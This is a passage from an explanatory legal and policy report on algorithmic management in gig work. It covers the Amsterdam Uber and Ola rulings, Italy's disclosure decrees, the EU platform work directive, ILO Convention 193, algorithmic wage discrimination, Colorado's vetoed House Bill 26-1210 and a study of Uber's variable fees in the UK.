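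The district court had accepted the review team as real human involvement, but the court of appeal asked what the team had done. Uber could not explain how its staff had influenced the outcome for three of the drivers, and there was no sign that anyone had asked for their side. WageIndicator, a foundation that collects labour-law information, reports in its case summary *April 2023* that Uber gave no examples or figures of cases in which it had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding. The court concluded that the review was not much more than a "purely symbolic act", in the translation by the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court.

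Losing access to the app ended the drivers' contracts and cost them significant income. These effects were serious enough for Article 22's ban on solely automated decisions to apply, so Uber had broken it. Uber had also broken Article 15 by refusing to explain the system, and its trade secrets did not justify a complete refusal.

The driver whom Uber had interviewed lost on both points. The interview made it plausible that a person had really intervened, so the closure was not solely automated, and neither the ban on such decisions nor the right to an explanation of the software applied. Yet Uber would have used the same fraud software in this case. An interview may well produce a fairer decision, but the driver doesn't learn from it which rule raised the suspicion or whether the software wrongly flagged a detour as fraud.

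The other two appeals dealt with everyday systems. Uber drivers asked how the company matched them with passengers, set fares in advance and calculated average ratings. Ola drivers asked about a fraud probability score, an "earning profile" and the allocation of rides. The court largely granted these requests and required the companies to disclose the factors they had considered and the weight of each "at an aggregated level", in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it.

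In October 2023 the court found that Uber had not complied with the ruling requiring it to provide the information. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

The narrow test covers more of gig work than it first appears to. Nobody reviews each match or fare before a driver sees it, so the only real dispute is whether the effect is significant. In a 2026 claim against Uber, summarized in WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a Dutch foundation alleges that using software to set drivers' pay and allocate rides breaks the ban itself, for drivers in seven countries since December 2020. If a court agreed, Uber would need a valid exception to keep using these systems, and explaining them would not be enough.

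### Italy's wide duty and its retreat

Italy has tried both a wide test and a narrow one within a year. Legislative Decree 104/2022, in force from August 2022, required employers to tell workers about automated decision-making or monitoring systems that supply relevant information for hiring, managing or dismissing people, assigning tasks, or monitoring and evaluating performance. The duty also covered some self-employed workers, including those whose work the client organises. Employers had to describe the system's purpose and logic, the main parameters used to program or train it, and the checks on its decisions.

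Under that wording, a system that only supplied relevant information was covered, so a tool that ranked job applicants for a manager could qualify. Employers complained of the burden, and the labour ministry soon tried to set limits. Under its Circular 19 of September 2022, the duty could still apply when human intervention was merely incidental. The circular excluded an electronic clock that records when staff arrive and leave, unless an automated process then leads to a decision by the employer.

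The government went further in May 2023 with Decree-Law 48/2023, which parliament confirmed as Law 85/2023. The decree added the word *integralmente* ("fully"), so the disclosure duty now covers only fully automated systems. It also exempted systems protected by industrial and commercial secrecy. An employer whose managers make a real choice after reading a software recommendation can now argue that it has nothing to disclose.

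Even after the amendment, the article describes systems that supply information for decisions, which suggests that a person may make the decision. A worker could therefore argue that "fully automated" describes how the system produces a score, whatever a manager then does with it. This is similar to the reasoning in SCHUFA. But the amendment was evidently meant to shorten the list of systems that employers must disclose, and the argument works against that purpose.

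Italy's later artificial intelligence law, Law 132/2025, kept the limit for employers in general by requiring them to tell workers about AI in the cases covered by the same amended article. For gig platforms, though, the EU directive obliges Italy to return to a wider test than full automation. Workers depend on national legislation for this, because under EU law an individual cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Italian courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, which would strengthen the argument about "fully" in a case against a platform.

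### "Take or support" against "generated by"

Under the EU directive, a system that supports a significant decision counts as an automated decision-making system even if the person using it thinks carefully and often disagrees with it. Courts therefore don't have to ask whether human involvement was meaningful, the question that decided the Amsterdam cases. All four Uber drivers could demand an explanation under the directive, including the one Uber interviewed.

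The European Union had a further reason to abandon "solely". Article 10(5) of the directive requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. Under the GDPR's narrow test, a platform that obeyed this rule would not have to explain the software behind its suspensions. Because the directive covers systems that "take or support" decisions, workers are entitled to both a human decision and an explanation of the software behind it.

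The directive doesn't say how little a system can contribute and still "support" a decision. The threshold must be lower than the "determining role" in SCHUFA, because the directive is meant to add to the GDPR's protection, but it presumably doesn't cover every program a manager opens. It would be sensible to include software that contributes an assessment of the worker, such as a score, flag, ranking or proposed penalty, and exclude software that only stores facts for a person to assess. The location log in the stolen meal case would then not count as support, but it would still be a monitoring system, so the platform would have to disclose what it records and why.

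Some records contain an assessment that is easy to miss. If a file lists a courier as "late 14 times", software may have set the time allowed for each trip, perhaps without accounting for a steep hill or a slow kitchen. In that case, a manager who relies on the file is relying on the software's judgement, so the file supports the decision in a way that raw locations and times do not.

Article 15 of Convention 193 gives workers a right to a written explanation only where decisions "are generated by an automated decision-making system". Under the same condition, workers can request a review, as appropriate, if the platform withholds money, suspends or deactivates their account, or ends their engagement. The convention does not define an automated decision-making system, so ratifying countries must decide how much of a decision the software has to produce for the decision to count.

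The word "generated" clearly fits a decision that software takes alone. It also fits a decision that an employee signs off, since the outcome exists before the employee sees it. It fits poorly when a person weighs a recommendation and then chooses. De Stefano notes that the spokespersons for employers and workers negotiated Article 15 behind closed doors, so the negotiating history offers little help and the text is the main guide.

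The article also requires "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano takes this to mean that a review must involve a person who can consider the worker's explanation, examine the facts and reverse the outcome. That person is involved after the decision, whereas Article 10(5) of the directive involves a person when the decision is made. A platform could exploit this difference by adding a quick human check before each suspension, then claiming that software did not generate the decision and that it owes no proper review afterwards. National laws can close this gap by stating that a decision still counts as generated by software if the human check rarely changes the result.

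For a suspended account, the three texts lead to these results:

| Human involvement | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | EU directive | Convention 193, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides alone | Covered | Covered; the suspension itself is unlawful | Covered |
| Software decides, a person confirms | Covered if the confirmation is a formality | Covered | Probably covered |
| Software recommends, a person chooses | Not covered, unless the person relies heavily on the software's result | Covered | Doubtful |
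| A person decides using software records | Not covered | Usually covered only as monitoring | Not covered, though Article 13 requires notice of monitoring |

### Simple rules, learned models and bought software

How much people are involved in a decision is separate from how sophisticated the software is. Platforms sometimes conflate the two by treating a rule written by a person as that person's decision, which the computer merely carries out. In the Uber case, however, the court found the three closures solely automated, even though people wrote the dozens of rules in the fraud software, because nobody had applied any judgement to the individual drivers.

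The same reasoning applies to a fixed formula. Suppose a platform pays €2.50 per delivery plus €0.80 per kilometre, and software measures the distance and calculates the total. A manager chose the two rates, but software calculates the price of each job, and the price of an assignment is one of the directive's listed examples. The disclosure would be short because the formula has only one variable, but it would still be useful if it told couriers whether the software measures the route they rode or a straight line on the map.

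Whether a spreadsheet supports a significant decision depends on how it is used. One that stores couriers' phone numbers does not. If a dispatcher sorts couriers by cancellations each Friday and suspends the bottom five, the spreadsheet supports the decision under the directive, because the suspensions depend on its ranking. Under the GDPR, whether the suspensions count as automated would depend on whether the dispatcher ever spares anyone in the bottom five.

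A first-come queue offers the next job to whoever has waited longest, and it uses no score or prediction. Drivers lining up in their cars at a station do the same thing without software, and no disclosure law aimed at automated systems would cover them. Once an app keeps the queue, the app decides who gets work. The rule sounds simple, but drivers may still need to know whether refusing a job, losing phone signal or stopping for the toilet sends them to the back.

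A machine-learned model derives its rule from past data instead of having a person write it, for example by estimating which accounts resemble those that turned out to be fraudulent. Neither the EU directive nor Article 13 of Convention 193 treats such models separately, but they are harder to explain. A firm can simply read a written rule, but it has to test a learned model to find out how much each factor matters, and the answer can change whenever the firm retrains the model. Exempting simple rules would leave out the systems that are easiest to explain, while exempting complex models would leave out those that workers are least able to work out themselves.

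The directive holds a platform responsible for explaining its software even if it bought the software from a vendor. A platform that buys a fraud score must therefore obtain the main parameters and their weights from the vendor, and would be wise to put this in the contract. Since SCHUFA, the vendor may also owe the worker an explanation under the GDPR if it calculates scores in its own right and its customers rely strongly on them. If the vendor only processes data on the platform's instructions, the worker would have to turn to the platform.

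### Whether the test should be broad or narrow

Supporters of a broad test argue that a narrow one would let platforms avoid disclosure through a nominal sign-off. Adding an employee who clicks "approve" costs little, and if the click ends the duty to disclose, platforms have no reason to give that employee enough time to review the decision. One reply is that courts can recognise a sham, as the Amsterdam court did.

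Courts can determine whether human review was real, but the process is slow and at the worker's expense. The Uber drivers lost on this point in 2021 and won in 2023, with support from a union and a data rights organisation. Platforms are also supposed to disclose automated systems before any dispute, but under a narrow test workers may have to win an argument about the platform's internal procedures before they learn that a system exists. Even a correct ruling would not help the driver whom Uber interviewed, since that review was probably real. Metikoš considers the main weakness of the narrow test to be that it misses decisions a person ultimately takes but in which an algorithm plays a crucial part.

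One argument for a narrow test is that managers use calendars, email filters, payroll software and search boxes, and each of these supports some decision about workers in a loose sense. A firm that had to describe them all would send its couriers a document too long to read, in which the fraud score would be hard to find. The burden would be heaviest for small firms with no legal department. Another argument is that if a manager really made the decision, the courier is owed the manager's reasons, and an account of the software may distract from them.

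This argument is strongest against a law that covers every employer and every effect, as Italy's roughly did in 2022. It is weaker against the EU directive, which binds only platforms and requires a full account only of significant decisions, so an email filter would rarely need one. The argument applies more strongly to the list of all categories of decision under Article 9(1)(c), although each category takes only a line to state.

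The concern about principle is a reason to require both explanations, as the directive does for suspensions that software decides or supports. The platform must give written reasons for the decision and separately disclose how the system works. A courier can then see whether the manager added anything to the software's result. With only the manager's reasons, the courier couldn't tell whether a phrase such as "repeated suspicious activity" was the manager's own conclusion or a label copied from the screen.

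## Pay set by algorithm

Platforms usually use software to set the pay for each job, but the inputs vary. The software may use only details of the trip, or also conditions in the area or what the platform knows about the driver. Pay that depends on the driver attracts the most criticism and is the hardest for outsiders to detect.

### Four ways to price one trip

If a published rate card sets pay at €1.20 per kilometre and €0.20 per minute, a hypothetical 8 km trip that lasts 20 minutes pays any driver €9.60 for the distance and €4.00 for the time, or €13.60 in total. Anyone who has the card and knows the trip's distance and duration can check the sum.

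Area-wide surge pricing applies a multiplier when free cars are scarce. If the software sets it at 1.25 for a district, the same trip pays €17.00 to every driver who takes it there at that moment. Trips that start on opposite sides of one street can pay differently, but drivers can follow the calculation if the app shows the multiplier and the zone's boundary.

An upfront offer is a single sum that the app shows before the driver accepts the trip. The software may start from distance and time, but it can also account for traffic, the chance of finding a passenger at the destination, or how many drivers have already turned the trip down. Drivers see the sum but not the formula, though two drivers in the same circumstances would see the same sum.

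An individualised offer also depends on data about the driver, such as how many trips they refused last month or when they usually stop work. Two drivers can therefore be offered different pay for the same job at the same place and time. On the screen, an individualised offer looks the same as an ordinary upfront offer.

Platforms can combine these methods, for example by making upfront offers with the rate card as a minimum. Under any method, the driver's pay affects how much of the fare the platform keeps.

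### What a gap of €1.20 proves

Suppose the platform offers this trip to one driver at €12.90 and to another at €14.10. The first offer is 70 cents below the rate card and the second is 50 cents above it, so the platform is not paying by the card alone. This doesn't show that the offers are individualised, because the gap has several possible causes.

| Possible reason for the gap | Record that would show it | Does pay depend on data about the driver? |
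|---|---|---|
| The offer includes the drive to the passenger, and one driver is farther away | Both drivers' positions when the offers went out | Only on location |
| The first driver refused, and the software raised the price | Times of the offers and of the refusal | No |
| Demand rose between the two offers | The area's multiplier at each moment | No |
| The platform is trying out two price levels on randomly chosen drivers | The list of test groups | No, only on the group |
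| The software predicts that the first driver will accept less | A forecast or score for each driver among the inputs | Yes |

An offer is individualised if replacing one driver's record with another's would change the sum, with the job, place and time kept the same. A platform can run this check on its own system, but drivers can only approximate it by sitting side by side with similar cars and comparing offers many times.

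A single difference between two drivers' offers is weak evidence that the platform sets pay using their individual records. If the same driver got the lower offer in 160 of 200 comparisons, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, but a long-running price test could still be the cause. Equal offers wouldn't rule out individualized pay, since the two drivers might have similar records.

An authority therefore needs more than payslips. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that regulators of payroll software examine a "decision trail" that shows which data the system used, which rule it applied, what changed and who approved the change. It also warns that employers may get scores on workers' reliability from outside firms. A platform may thus base its offer to a driver on more than its own records.

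### Dubal's concept of algorithmic wage discrimination

The best-known criticism of such pay is Dubal's *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), a law review article based on several years of fieldwork among ride-hailing drivers and other on-demand workers who were organising. Dubal, a law professor in California, defines algorithmic wage discrimination as paying individual workers different hourly wages for "broadly similar work". Firms calculate these wages with constantly changing formulas and detailed data on location, behaviour, demand, supply or other factors.

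Dubal's concept covers more than individualised offers. Supply and demand are among the data it includes in pay-setting, so surge pricing can fall within it. It is also based on hourly earnings and includes the software's decisions about who gets work. Suppose two drivers each get €13.60 for every 20-minute trip, but one waits 10 minutes between trips and the other waits 30. The first earns €27.20 an hour and the second €16.32. If software caused the difference in waiting time, the concept could apply even though the platform paid both drivers strictly by the rate card.

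Another legal scholar, Zephyr Teachout, distinguished five forms of personalised pay: rewards for closely monitored productivity, game-like incentives, extra pay for lifestyle choices such as exercise, pay that follows demand, and experiments on what workers will respond to. Dubal reduces these to two. In the first, mostly found in ordinary employment, pay depends on an analysis of productivity alone. In the second, most common in on-demand work by independent contractors, firms combine productivity with supply, demand and other personalised data to keep labour costs down.

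Dubal derives the second form from price discrimination, in which a seller charges each customer as much as that customer seems willing to pay. Here, an employer pays each worker as little as that worker seems willing to accept. The economist Kala (2025) describes how platforms could do this by inferring drivers' and couriers' preferences from the data they produce whenever they log in, wait, or accept or reject a job.

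In the invented example, the first driver might have accepted almost every offer of about €1.60 a kilometre, while the second usually refuses anything below €1.75. Those rates come to €12.80 and €14.00 for 8 km. Software that pays each driver slightly more than their minimum might well offer €12.90 and €14.10. The choosier driver would then earn more than the rate card pays, and the driver who can't afford to refuse would earn less.

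Kala attributes the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" to Dubal but defines it more narrowly, as different hourly pay for the same task based on preferences that an algorithm has inferred. This definition excludes surge pricing and bonuses for punctuality. The claim that platforms practise algorithmic wage discrimination may rely on either definition, and it is much easier to prove under Dubal's.

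Dubal argues that the practice conflicts with long-standing legal principles of fair wage-setting and with the spirit of equal pay for equal work. Firms can calculate what it takes to get a particular behaviour, while workers can only guess how firms set their pay. She does not think more transparency would be enough, and proposes a ban that workers cannot waive by contract. This is reasonable, because a driver who learns that the software has estimated her lowest acceptable price still needs the money.

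Disclosure can still help. If drivers knew that refusing low-paying trips led to better offers, more of them would refuse, and the platform would gain less from the estimate. But this works only for drivers with some savings or another app to turn to.

Employee status would not end the practice either. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability* notes that American employees have a minimum wage, overtime pay and the right to unionise, but the minimum is low and the law exempts some waiting time. Uber and Lyft could employ their drivers and still use personalised pay to steer them.

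### How strong the evidence is

Gig platforms use software to calculate pay, but there is less evidence on whether they tailor it to the individual worker.

In 2023 two brothers who drive for Uber sat in the same room, opened their apps and filmed the offers. According to an NPR report carried by WFDD (2023), Uber showed them nearly identical jobs but offered one of them slightly more. The brothers could only guess at the reason. Their distance from the passenger is unlikely to explain the gap, because they sat together. A price test on randomly chosen drivers could explain it, as could small differences between the jobs.

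Dubal's fieldwork is better evidence of how drivers experience their pay than of how software calculates it. She hedges her claim about the calculation, writing that firms pay workers "perhaps" as little as the system determines they may accept.

The evidence is firmer for pay that depends on performance. Small firms that employ their own drivers deliver many of Amazon's parcels, and Amazon pays these firms bonuses based on scorecards. Dubal found that algorithms score each driver on safety, reliability and other measures. In one case, AI cameras in the vans penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and the firm lost its bonus. A White House document cited this as a faulty automated system. Dubal asks whether the real harm lies in the payment system, which would shift risk onto workers even if the cameras made no mistakes. Data about individual drivers clearly affected the bonus, but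 Amazon paid it to their employer, and the data concerned their driving, not the lowest pay they would accept.

Platforms' statements about their own pay rarely settle whether it varies by courier. Of the pay factors Wolt publishes, only the position from which distance is measured depends on the courier. Wolt also says it ignores ratings and performance measures, but that statement covers how it chooses whom to offer a job, not how much it pays. These statements therefore don't rule out the unequal offers and selective pay tests that the trade union letter to Wolt Slovenia asked about.

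Other platforms hold data that would make individual pricing possible. In the Amsterdam litigation, Ola drivers asked for information about an "earning profile", but its existence doesn't show that Ola used it to set anyone's fares. A platform that promises only not to use ratings could still base individual pay on past acceptances, working hours, or any score or test group based on them. To rule out individualised pay, it would have to state that it uses none of these.

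### Colorado's House Bill 26-1210

Colorado came close to banning the practice with the General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1210* (2026), which would have prohibited companies from individualising the prices they charge consumers or the wages they offer workers. It would have covered anyone who works for another person's benefit, including self-employed drivers and couriers, but not government workers.

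The ban turned on four definitions:

- A "price or wage setting algorithm" is any technology that processes surveillance data, with or without artificial intelligence, and is a substantial factor in setting a price or wage.
- "Surveillance data" means data obtained by observing, surveilling or drawing inferences about a consumer or worker, if it relates to the personal characteristics, online behaviour or biometrics of that person or of a group to which the person belongs.
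- A "substantial factor" is one that is "more than a de minimis or incidental factor".
- A "wage" includes bonuses and other incentives, as well as task assignments that directly affect earnings.

The bill thus followed Dubal in treating the allocation of work as part of pay. Including groups closed a loophole, since a platform could otherwise sort its drivers into 50 pay tiers and claim that it had not individualised their pay. Any more than trivial influence would count as a substantial factor.

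The definition of surveillance data was extremely wide. Personal characteristics included any personal data as defined in Colorado's privacy law, which broadly means information that can be linked to an identifiable person. The position of a driver's phone would almost certainly count, so even ordinary pay by distance could involve surveillance data if the software measured the distance by tracking the driver.

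Under the exceptions, a company could offer individual wages if it based them only on data about that worker that related directly to seniority or to the tasks the worker was hired to perform, including performance and new business. It also had to disclose in plain language which data the algorithm considered and how, both before hiring and to everyone whose pay the algorithm helped to set. An otherwise permitted bonus for punctuality was therefore unlawful if the company kept the rule secret.

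Disclosing a forbidden factor would not have made its use lawful, so the platform could not have justified the first driver's €12.90 by telling her it was based on a forecast of what she would accept. If the amount was based on her record of late pick-ups, the platform could have justified it by explaining the rule. The bill did not specify whether refused offers were a measure of performance, and a platform might have tried to present them as one. But a driver who refuses a trip hasn't performed it badly, and the word "solely" suggests that courts should read the exception narrowly.

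Any company using such an algorithm would also have had to publish procedures for keeping the data accurate, for telling workers how it produced "particular wages", and for letting them correct errors. Violations would have counted as deceptive trade practices under Colorado's consumer protection law.

The bill expressly allowed consumer prices to differ based on distance, time, and supply and demand, but its wage half had no such exception. A platform could have charged passengers more during a shortage of cars, but a multiplier on drivers' pay might have been prohibited if its calculation used drivers' tracked positions. The exception for task-related data would not have helped, because demand in a district is not data specific to one worker. The platform could have argued that a count of cars is not information about any person's characteristics, and the text allowed either reading.

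### The veto and what other states have done

The Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026), the official record of the bill, shows that the Senate approved it 19 to 15 on 6 May 2026. The next day the House accepted the Senate's amendments 43 to 21 and repassed the bill 41 to 23, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on 2 June. The summary on the same page still describes the bill "as enacted", which could mislead readers who skip the list of dates.

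Polis objected mainly to the bill's breadth. *Colorado governor rejects bill to ban individualized pricing* (Colorado Politics, 2026) quotes his veto letter, in which he wrote that he found "little comfort" in a list of permitted discounts, because acceptable discounts missing from the list could lead to enforcement action. He also pointed to Senate Bill 26-189, which he had recently signed. He said it gives consumers and workers more transparency when automated tools lead to an unfair price or wage, and makes clear that companies are accountable if their use of such tools breaks anti-discrimination law. The vetoed bill would have banned the practice itself.

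He also complained that the bill would capture any technology that "incidentally influences" a price or wage, according to Kiowa County Press' *Colorado governor discusses vetoing 12 of his party's bills*. This is hard to reconcile with the text, which explicitly excluded incidental factors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis* (2026), a letter urging the veto, made the stronger objection that the definition of surveillance data was too broad. Supporters replied that the bill's exceptions dealt with this, and EPIC's *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026), by a privacy group that had testified for the bill, stresses its long list of exemptions for discounts. That is a good answer for shoppers but a weaker one for drivers, because the part of the bill that covered them had far fewer exceptions.

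No state appears to have adopted a comparable rule on pay since the veto. A similar proposal, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4987* (2026), went back to the House Rules Committee in March. Its synopsis refers to wages paid to "an employee", so it might not have covered self-employed gig workers. California adopted four laws on AI at work on 30 September, but none regulates how software sets pay. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), they deal with discipline and dismissal, notices of mass layoffs, emotion-reading surveillance and monitoring in workplace bathrooms.

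Lawmakers have moved faster to protect customers than gig workers. In 2026, Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey all restricted the use of personal data to set consumer prices, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) explains. From February 2027, Connecticut will ban the practice for shops and food delivery services, and will require many other businesses to display the notice "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". A ride-hailing company that raised a fare this way would seem to have to show the passenger that notice, but the law would not require it to tell the driver if it had used the driver's data to lower the pay for the trip.

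### Testing the data used or the effect on earnings

The scope of Colorado's bill depended on the data used to set wages, while the EU directive's depends on how a decision affects workers. The directive's examples include the price of a single job. Most ways of setting pay therefore fall under the directive, whatever data the software uses.

| Way of setting pay | House Bill 26-1210 | EU directive |
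|---|---|---|
| Rate card | Covered if the software tracks the driver; lawful once disclosed | Covered |
| Surge pricing | Unclear; probably banned if covered | Covered |
| Upfront offer based on the job alone | Depends on whether the job data come from tracking people | Covered |
| Offer based on the driver's record | Banned, unless the data concern seniority or the tasks and the platform discloses them | Covered; the platform must explain how the record affects pay |
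| Legal pay floor computed by software | Covered if it uses the driver's recorded trips or hours; lawful once disclosed | Covered on its wording |

The directive covers the rate card, as it does any fixed formula that software applies to each job. Under a test based on data, whether the card is covered might depend on where the software gets the 8 km, a map or the driver's phone. The driver earns €13.60 either way and has the same interest in knowing how the platform measures the distance.

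Surge pricing is a more serious problem for a test based on personal data, because a multiplier can raise or cut a driver's earnings by a quarter without using any data about that driver. If the test excludes surge pricing, drivers learn nothing about one of the largest influences on their pay. Including it because the software counted the cars would defeat the test's purpose, which is to separate personal data from market conditions.

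A legal pay floor may leave the platform no choice about the result. If a law guarantees €1.10 per kilometre and €0.22 per minute, the floor for the trip is €8.80 plus €4.40, or €13.20. The platform must then add 30 cents to the €12.90 offer and nothing to the €14.10 one, which shrinks the gap between the two drivers' pay to 90 cents.

Other pay floors apply to a whole week. If the law guarantees €15 for each hour spent on jobs, a driver who earned €420 in 30 such hours is owed €30 more, while one who earned €470 gets nothing extra. Because the software must use each driver's own hours and earnings to calculate the payment, a data test treats it as individualised, although it is only meant to bring everyone up to the same minimum. House Bill 26-1210 exempted work needed to comply with anti-discrimination and pay equity laws, but not the calculation of a minimum wage. The platform would therefore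 have had to rely on the exception for task-related data and disclose the calculation.

A platform could argue that the directive shouldn't apply to such a floor either, because the legislature made the decision and the software only carries it out. That is persuasive for the rates but not for the inputs the platform supplies. Someone has to decide whether paid time starts when the driver accepts the trip or when the passenger gets in. At €0.22 a minute, a six-minute drive to the passenger is worth €1.32, more than the gap between the two offers. A driver needs to know which rule the software applies to notice an underpayment.

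The better test depends on whether the law bans a practice or requires firms to disclose it. A ban has to separate harmful practices from harmless ones. All pay practices affect earnings, so a test based on that effect can't separate them. A test based on the data used is sensible, even if Colorado's version is clumsy. A disclosure duty can cover harmless practices too, because explaining them takes little effort.

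Making disclosure depend on whether a system uses the worker's data would also be impractical. A driver can see that software priced the trip, but not whether it used her record. If the duty applied only when it did, she would have to prove how the system works before she could ask about it, as under the GDPR's narrow test. Under the directive, the data becomes relevant at the next stage, when the platform has to explain how a worker's personal data or behaviour influences the result. To answer the driver offered €12.90 properly, the platform would have to tell her whether her past acceptances lowered the price, and roughly how much they counted compared with distance and demand.

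## Platform fees that change from job to job

The platform fee is the part of the customer's payment that the platform keeps. Some platforms take a fixed percentage. Others set the customer's price and the worker's pay separately and keep the difference, so the fee can change with every job. A driver may know what a trip paid without knowing what the passenger paid for it.

### A fixed percentage or a remainder

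Suppose a passenger pays €20 for a trip and the driver gets €15. The platform keeps €5, or 25%. On another trip the passenger pays €30 and the driver again gets €15, so the platform keeps €15, or 50%. Over both trips, the platform keeps €20 of the €50 passengers paid, or 40%.

With a fixed commission of 25%, the driver would have earned €22.50 from the €30 trip. She could also have worked out the fare from her pay, since €15 would mean a fare of €20. If the platform sets fares and pay separately, she cannot tell the fare from her €15. The passenger might have paid €12, in which case the platform lost €3. A 25% commission on that fare would have left her €9, so a variable fee can protect her from low fares as well as reduce her share of high ones.

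She learns a little more from a weekly average. If the app shows that the platform kept 40% over the two trips, she can work out that her €30 was 60% of the fares and that passengers paid €50 in total. She can't tell whether each paid €25 or one paid much more than the other. If the app instead averaged the two trips' rates, 25% and 50%, it would show 37.5%, because that method gives a cheap trip the same weight as an expensive one.

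### What drivers' records show about Uber in the UK

When Uber launched in the UK, it based fares on distance and time and kept 20%, later 25%. In February 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, and by that summer it had extended the system to the whole country. Software now calculates the fare and the driver's pay independently, using factors such as location, time and the likelihood of a cancellation. Uber also stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid, and barred drivers from asking them.

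*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses data obtained from Uber through drivers' right of access to their personal data. The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that requests data from platforms on behalf of gig workers. Uber supplied files for 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Fares and driver payments were in separate tables with no shared trip number, so the researchers matched them by time.

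| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After dynamic pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's fee, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's fee, median | 25% | 29% |
| Fares minus driver pay, per hour of work as Uber counts it | £8.47 | £11.70 |
| Driver's hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Driver's hourly pay, not counting waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |

The hourly pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after it. They are adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance. The figures for fares minus pay compare longer periods, from January 2020 to February 2022 and from March 2023 to October 2024.

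Uber's mean fee stayed at 25%, but the fee varied widely from trip to trip. On many trips Uber kept 40% to 50% of the fare, on some it kept more than half, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Drivers earned less per minute on trips with expensive fares, and Uber kept a larger percentage of those fares, which is how it could keep 38% more per hour while the mean fee stayed the same. For example, if a platform keeps nothing from a €10 trip and half of a €40 trip, its average fee is 25%, but it has kept €20 out of €50, or 40%.

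Hourly pay fell by about 14% when waiting time is counted and by 3% when it is not, so most of the loss came from longer waits between trips. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

The fall in pay is weaker evidence against dynamic pricing than the spread in fees. The spread comes directly from the new system, because a fixed commission can't produce it. Pay and waiting time also depend on passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers, and Binns and colleagues say they can't separate these causes. Their sample is small compared with the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and drivers who sign up with a campaigning organisation may be more likely to have had problems with Uber.

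Before the study came out, Uber responded to press reports of fees as high as 47%. A spokesman said that this was "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the rate had "remained stable for many years". The mean in the study supports him, but the complaints were about particular trips. Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing drivers a weekly average fee. It subtracts passenger discounts and charges owed to third parties before calculating the fee, while Binns and colleagues used the full fare. If a passenger pays €18 for a €20 trip because of a promotion and the driver gets €15, the fee is €3 by Uber's method and €5 by the study's.

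Drivers can relearn what trips pay under such a system, but not what passengers pay. Binns and colleagues trained a statistical model on each year's trips to predict pay the following year. The model trained on 2022 failed completely on 2023, when dynamic pricing began, but the one trained on 2023 predicted 2024 well. Pay had therefore settled into a new pattern that experienced drivers might learn to recognise. But a driver paid €15 for a trip could not tell from experience whether the passenger had paid €20 or €30.

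### Whether the fee is a decision about the worker

It is unclear whether the fee falls under the EU directive's example of decisions on workers' earnings, "including the pricing of individual assignments".

A platform could argue that the driver earns €15 whether the passenger pays €20 or €30, so the software that raised the fare made a decision about the passenger, and the fee is only what remains after the driver is paid. The wording supports this argument, because "including" makes the pricing of assignments a part of workers' earnings.

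The driver could answer that "pricing" ordinarily means what a customer pays. Recital 5 of the directive uses "remuneration for the work" for pay, so "pricing" may mean something broader. Higher fares can also affect workers who get none of the extra money. If some passengers refuse to pay €30, there will be fewer trips to assign, and access to assignments is another of the directive's examples.

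The platform has the better argument on the wording, but only if the two calculations are separate. If the software instead starts with the €30 fare, reserves €15 for the platform and offers the driver the rest, the fee determines her pay, and the platform should disclose it as one of the main parameters. With a fixed commission, the software that sets the fare also sets the driver's earnings, so the directive covers that software too. The driver can't tell whether the calculations are separate, because either method can produce an offer of €15.

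Even if the directive covers the fee, its disclosure rules would give the driver the main factors behind it and their importance, not the fare for a particular trip. She could ask for her data, as the British drivers did, but whether it showed the fee would depend on how the platform keeps its records. Between February 2022 and February 2023, the "original fare" in Uber's files no longer matched what passengers had paid, so the researchers could not calculate the fee for that year.

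### Whether the fee is a deduction

Under Article 11 of Convention 193, countries that ratify the convention must take appropriate measures to make platforms give workers accurate, timely and easily understandable information on their pay "and any deductions made". De Stefano argues that workers need this information because their pay may depend on factors such as dynamic pricing, commissions and fees.

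His reading works well for a traditional commission. If the contract entitles the driver to the €20 fare and lets the platform take €5, the €5 is a deduction and the platform must report it. But the convention defines pay as the amount due to the worker under law, collective agreements or contract. If the contract entitles her to only €15, the platform can say that it paid her in full and deducted nothing.

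Until February 2022, Uber's British files listed a commission charge for each trip. The charge disappeared from them when Uber changed its terms, after the UK Supreme Court ruled that its drivers were workers with employment rights. Uber said passengers would now pay the company directly instead of the driver, so a service fee was no longer a suitable way to collect its share.

Platforms have another reason to avoid the word "deduction". Article 10 of the convention allows deductions only as far as national law or collective agreements authorise them. *Making Gig Work Pay*, an article on the labour law blog OnLabor, argues that this provision, read with the ILO's older convention on wages, effectively bars platforms from making deductions unilaterally. A commission authorised only by the platform's standard contract could then be unlawful. Governments may therefore hesitate to classify every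 platform fee as a deduction, even if they want drivers to see the fees. They can avoid the problem by requiring platforms to show the customer's price next to the worker's pay, whatever the contract calls the difference.

### Colorado's laws on ride-hailing and delivery

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-075* (2024) covers ride-hailing companies, meaning those that connect passengers with drivers through a digital platform, whether or not the drivers are employees. Companies that mainly carry children, or that work mostly under school or government contracts, can be exempt if they meet further conditions.

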